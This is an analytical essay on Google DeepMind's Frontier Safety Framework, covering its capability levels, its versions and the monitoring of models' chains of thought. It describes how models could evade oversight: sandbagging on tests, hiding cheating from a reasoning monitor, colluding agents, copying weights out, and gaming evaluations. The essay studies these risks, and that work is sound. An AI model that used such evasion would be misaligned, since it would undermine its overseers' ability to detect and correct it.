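Google's rules for its own models are in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It centers on "critical capability levels", the abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Staff set each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to such harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the critical level if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe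 scale.

Staff test a new frontier model before its first release outside Google. They also test later versions that are significantly more capable. Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

The alert must be set further below the critical level when progress is faster. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. An ability growing at that rate increases 3.2-fold in six months, so with assessments six months apart, the alert would have to go off at less than a third of the critical level. The framework therefore allows for more frequent tests or earlier alerts when progress is fast.

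When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to a critical level and prepares a response. One kind of protection keeps outsiders from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, since a thief could remove the safeguards. The other kind limits what people or the model can do with its abilities, for example by monitoring use, checking who the users are and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before release.

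When a model reaches a critical level, Google can keep developing it as long as Google judges the security of the weights adequate, even if the other safeguards aren't ready. For misuse, Google requires those other safeguards only before releasing the model to outsiders.

The framework also lets Google consider what competitors have released. If another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds less risk. This reasoning holds for any single release, but every company can use it. After one careless release, every other company can call its own added risk small, and the least careful company's safeguards begin to set the standard for everyone.

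An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the latest edition is an improvement but still relies on internal judgment, with little external accountability. It calls the new governance section thin, which is fair because the section is one short paragraph and doesn't specify who makes the final decision or what happens if staff disagree.

### Four versions in two years

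Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1 was still the newest as of late September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). The policy database AGORA summarizes the early versions in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

| Version | Date | Main contents or changes |
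|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developer didn't intend |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation, sharpens the definitions, and extends safety reviews to large internal uses |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Adds a lower class of "tracked" levels, combines AI research with misalignment, and recommends stronger security against misuse |

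The two tracked levels are for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers misalignment. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it aimed to reserve the strictest rules for the most critical threats. The tracked levels cover the less serious threats that this approach left out.

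In version 1.0, Google also aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training on a finished model. If effective compute grows 10× a year, a sixfold increase takes a little over nine months. The current version sets no fixed multiple and ties testing to releases and signs of new abilities.

### The levels for AI research

The framework's two critical levels for AI that improves AI are the part closest to Genewein's subject. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost as the team.

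The wording of the acceleration level has become less precise over time. Version 1.0 gave the example of a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, version 2.0 gave the example of AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate, and the current version gives no number. This could matter soon, because a doubling at Google like the one METR found at Anthropic would have come close to the version 2.0 example, but under the current text Google decides whether a doubling is substantial. Google found no significant acceleration of this kind when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon.

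One argument for the vaguer wording is that there is no agreed measure of the pace of AI research, so a precise number could give false confidence or tempt people to choose whichever measure gives the most convenient answer. A company could still publish several measures and commit to act if any two of them doubled.

Google also cannot show that progress has reached the acceleration level until the faster research has been under way for a while, so it has to rely mainly on the alert threshold for warning. Google has an advantage over outside testers because it can observe its own researchers. The framework allows it to use this evidence, on the grounds that no other group is likely to put much more effort into automating AI research than Google does.

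The automation level depends on cost as well as ability. If an AI system could do a team's work today at 64 times the team's cost, and costs fell fourfold a year, it would reach the level in three years without becoming more skilled. A forecast of falling costs can therefore be used to predict when Google will cross its own threshold, although the framework does not include this connection.

Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection for these models than for those that reach a misuse level. It uses a scale from the research organization RAND, on which a higher number means protection against more capable attackers:

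| Critical level | Recommended security | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the likeliest attackers are less capable or society has other defenses |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could move on to even more powerful models |
| Automation of AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon far surpass every other level |

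The framework mentions something like an ASI only in its explanation of level 4, which warns of a catastrophe if nobody can defend against "rapidly improving and potentially superhuman AI systems wielded by threat actors". This wording presents the thief as the main danger. A superhuman system that stayed in Google's data centers and pursued its own aims would be at least as serious. Security measures against theft would only partly help, although the framework does say that they also make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

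Safeguards for models that reach these levels also apply inside the company. The framework classifies automated AI research as a "high-risk internal deployment", so Google has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before using such a model for that research. This is probably the most useful rule in the document for the move to ASI, because a self-improvement loop could run for many generations before any public release, and a rule that applied only to releases would not cover that period.

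### The level for misalignment

The tracked level for misalignment concerns situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is a model's ability to find out and use relevant facts about where it is running, such as whether anyone is checking its work, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

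"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof in the right place, because Google can act once it finds that a model has become capable of scheming, without first catching it doing so. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes sixteen tests for these two abilities. A model that fails them very likely couldn't scheme successfully in real use, whatever its goals.

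This argument works only for weak models. A model that passes the tests might still be harmless, but its developer needs another reason to believe so. A model might also fail the tests on purpose, but only if it already had much of the awareness they measure. The argument can't apply to an ASI, which by definition outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything and so would also outperform them at evading guards.

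Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google periodically assesses the risk and adds safeguards if necessary. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. Evidence of harmless tendencies is weaker than evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause harm, because a model with enough awareness and stealth to be a concern might also be able to hide its tendencies from testers.

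Version 3.1 has no critical level for misalignment alone and covers severe misalignment only through its two levels for AI research. A model could therefore become extremely good at evading oversight without ever requiring a safety case, as long as it remained mediocre at research. This may be unlikely, since abilities tend to improve together, but today's agents are much better at some tasks than others. Version 2.0 had a second, higher level for models that might undermine human control even under automated monitoring. At the time, Google said it was still researching what to do about such models. Version 3.1 doesn't include that level, although those models would be closer to the ones Genewein writes about.

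### Reading a model's reasoning

The safeguard named in the framework for a model past the tracked level is monitoring of its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Shah and Anca Dragan, who both co-wrote the April 2025 paper, discuss this monitoring in *The case for reasoning transparency* (2026). The DeepMind Institute summarizes their argument as saying that a model's chain of thought is a window into its reasoning, that monitors can look through it for signs of scheming and deception, and that people "must strive to keep that window open".

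A larger group that included Shah, Dragan, Legg and Dafoe explained in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) why there is a window for monitoring models' reasoning. Current language models can do only a limited amount of thinking before they produce each word, so for hard problems they have to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person needs paper for long division. A model would probably have to write down some of a complicated plan to deceive somebody for the same reason. The text is less reliable for easy problems, because the model doesn't need it and may only be inventing a justification.

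Developers could accidentally lose the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. In an experiment at OpenAI in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers could also build models that think in long lists of numbers instead of words, which might be more efficient but would leave monitors with nothing to read. That would be the kind of paradigm shift Genewein lists as a route to ASI. A laboratory and its competitors would then each have to choose between a faster route and a safer one.

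The volume of reasoning to monitor becomes a problem well before superintelligence. A million agents that each write 1,000 words of reasoning an hour would produce a billion words an hour. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 67,000 people, so other AI systems would have to do almost all the monitoring. Monitoring also works best against an agent that plans something by itself. In a group, every agent's reasoning can look innocent while the group does harm, as when two sellers match each other's prices.

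Reading a model's chain of thought is still one of the few ways to catch a capable model before it acts, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* presents it as an opportunity that may not last. It is therefore a good safeguard for the first part of the transition, during which researchers would need to find a replacement.

### Hassabis's proposal for testing

*A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, by Demis Hassabis, has a similar name to the Frontier Safety Framework but a different purpose. It first appeared on X. The DeepMind Institute describes it as a dynamic approach to testing frontier models' capabilities that supports innovation and gives developers a reason to act responsibly.

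Dynamic testing makes sense because fixed tests and fixed limits on computing power both go out of date quickly. But whoever keeps revising the tests has a lot of power over which models reach the market. If companies control the revisions, they can make the tests easier. If a government does, it needs staff who understand the newest models about as well as the companies do.

Hassabis's essay is closer to the company's safety rules than to Genewein's essay because it concerns what developers should do with the next model. With it, readers of the DeepMind Institute can find proposals for controlling AI alongside Genewein's forecast of it.

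### Which risks each document covers

The table compares the three long documents. *From AGI to ASI* represents Genewein's work because it covers the same pathways as the essay at much greater length.

| Risk | April 2025 paper | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | *From AGI to ASI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | In depth | In depth | Mentioned |
| Misalignment | In depth | In depth | Mentioned |
| Deception by AI systems | In depth | In depth | Mentioned |
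| Loss of human control | In depth | In depth | Mentioned |
| Mistakes and accidents | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
| Self-improvement that outpaces oversight | Mentioned | In depth | In depth |
| Work too advanced for people to evaluate | In depth | Absent | In depth |
| Collusion and cascades among agents | Mentioned | Absent | In depth |
| Upheaval in work and politics | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |

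The essay raises the difficulty of evaluating superhuman work and the pressure that the transition would put on society, according to GIGAZINE. The safety documents thoroughly cover the first four risks in the table, in which a hostile person or a misaligned system causes the harm. Genewein and colleagues are more thorough on harms that come from speed and numbers. None of the three documents covers upheaval in work and politics in depth, so readers would have to turn to the Institute's economists for Google DeepMind's thinking on that.

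The April 2025 paper and the June report overlap most on evaluation. Both describe checking superhuman work as a central unsolved problem and suggest that AI might help. The paper warns that a model might deceive its judges, and the report also warns that nobody may be able to tell whether AI is still improving. A test that a model can game is unreliable for both purposes, so research on one problem should help with the other.

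### Thresholds and a continuum

The framework divides abilities into levels because a company has to make decisions, such as whether to release a model. Doctors similarly need a blood pressure at which to prescribe a drug, even though the risk of a stroke rises smoothly. Genewein's continuum has no such thresholds, and it doesn't need them to describe where AI might go.

The difficulty is that the framework's highest level, a model that can do the work of a team of Google researchers at about the same cost, is fairly near the start of Genewein's continuum from AGI to ASI. The framework has no higher level for a system that replaces a whole laboratory, or for one that outperforms 20,000 experts.

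Google could reply that it doesn't need more levels yet, because a model past the automation level already falls under the strictest rules. The framework says that people can't always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond the current frontier, so Google can decide on them when a model gets there. This is reasonable if progress is slow enough. But progress might become much faster at the automation level, so the plan postpones the hardest decisions until people would have the least time to make them.

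### One developer and a whole society

The framework governs only Google's models, whereas Genewein writes about what happens when AI becomes cheap everywhere, including models that Google didn't build. A bookkeeping model with no dangerous abilities could pass every test in the framework and still put hundreds of thousands of people out of work. The framework reasonably leaves such effects to Google's other policies, but a company can follow its safety rules perfectly and still have little influence over the disruption.

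Falling costs also limit what one developer's safeguards can achieve against misuse. Suppose Google keeps a dangerous ability behind strict controls, and developing a model with that ability costs $1 billion. If the cost falls fourfold a year, another group could develop one for about $1 million after five years. The controls would have given others five years to strengthen defenses, but the benefit would depend on what hospitals, software companies and governments did in that time, and the framework doesn't cover them.

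Google DeepMind recognizes part of this problem. It says that some safeguards do society much less good if other developers don't use them, and that the whole field would have to adopt security level 4. Even a company that protects its weights extremely well achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a competitor. The framework cannot make competitors comply, so here too its success depends on the wider preparation that Genewein calls for.

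Preparing society also depends on controlling individual models, and doing one well doesn't make up for neglecting the other. Governments could prepare very well for job losses and still suffer a catastrophe because one laboratory failed to notice that its model was evading oversight.

### A change of view, or a difference of genre

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper starts from severe harm and sets aside superintelligence, which is the starting point of Genewein's November 2026 essay. Because the essay gives much less space to severe harm, someone who read only these two might conclude that the company had become less worried.

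Some changes in the company's rules fit that explanation. Between versions 2.0 and 3.1 of the framework, the company removed the numerical example for the acceleration of AI research and the higher level for misalignment. The remaining misalignment level is in a class for significant but not severe harm, a surprisingly mild label for a model that might undermine human control.

More of the evidence suggests that Google DeepMind still worries about misalignment. Version 3.1 also added regular risk assessments to what had been an exploratory approach to misalignment, and it recommended stronger security. The safety report that Google published on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, a month before Genewein's essay, has about thirty pages on loss of control, including a section on whether the model recognized tests and deliberately did badly on them. The company would be unlikely to do this work,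 or to let its chief safety researchers publish an essay about scheming on the same platform as Genewein's, if it had stopped worrying about misalignment.

Authorship and genre explain the contrast better. Shah's job is to make the next few models safe, and employees need to be able to use the framework to decide what to do with a particular model. Genewein wrote a forecast for general readers, under the Institute's disclaimer that its essays aren't Google's official view. Legg, Dafoe and Albanie worked on both the April 2025 paper and the June report, which also differ in emphasis. The simpler explanation is that they were helping with different tasks, though all three could have changed their minds within fourteen months.

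Google DeepMind's attention seems to have shifted toward superintelligence. Its main safety plan, from April 2025, did not cover the new risks of superintelligence. By June 2026, its researchers had published a long report on how superintelligence might arise. There is so far no safety plan of similar length for the systems that report describes.
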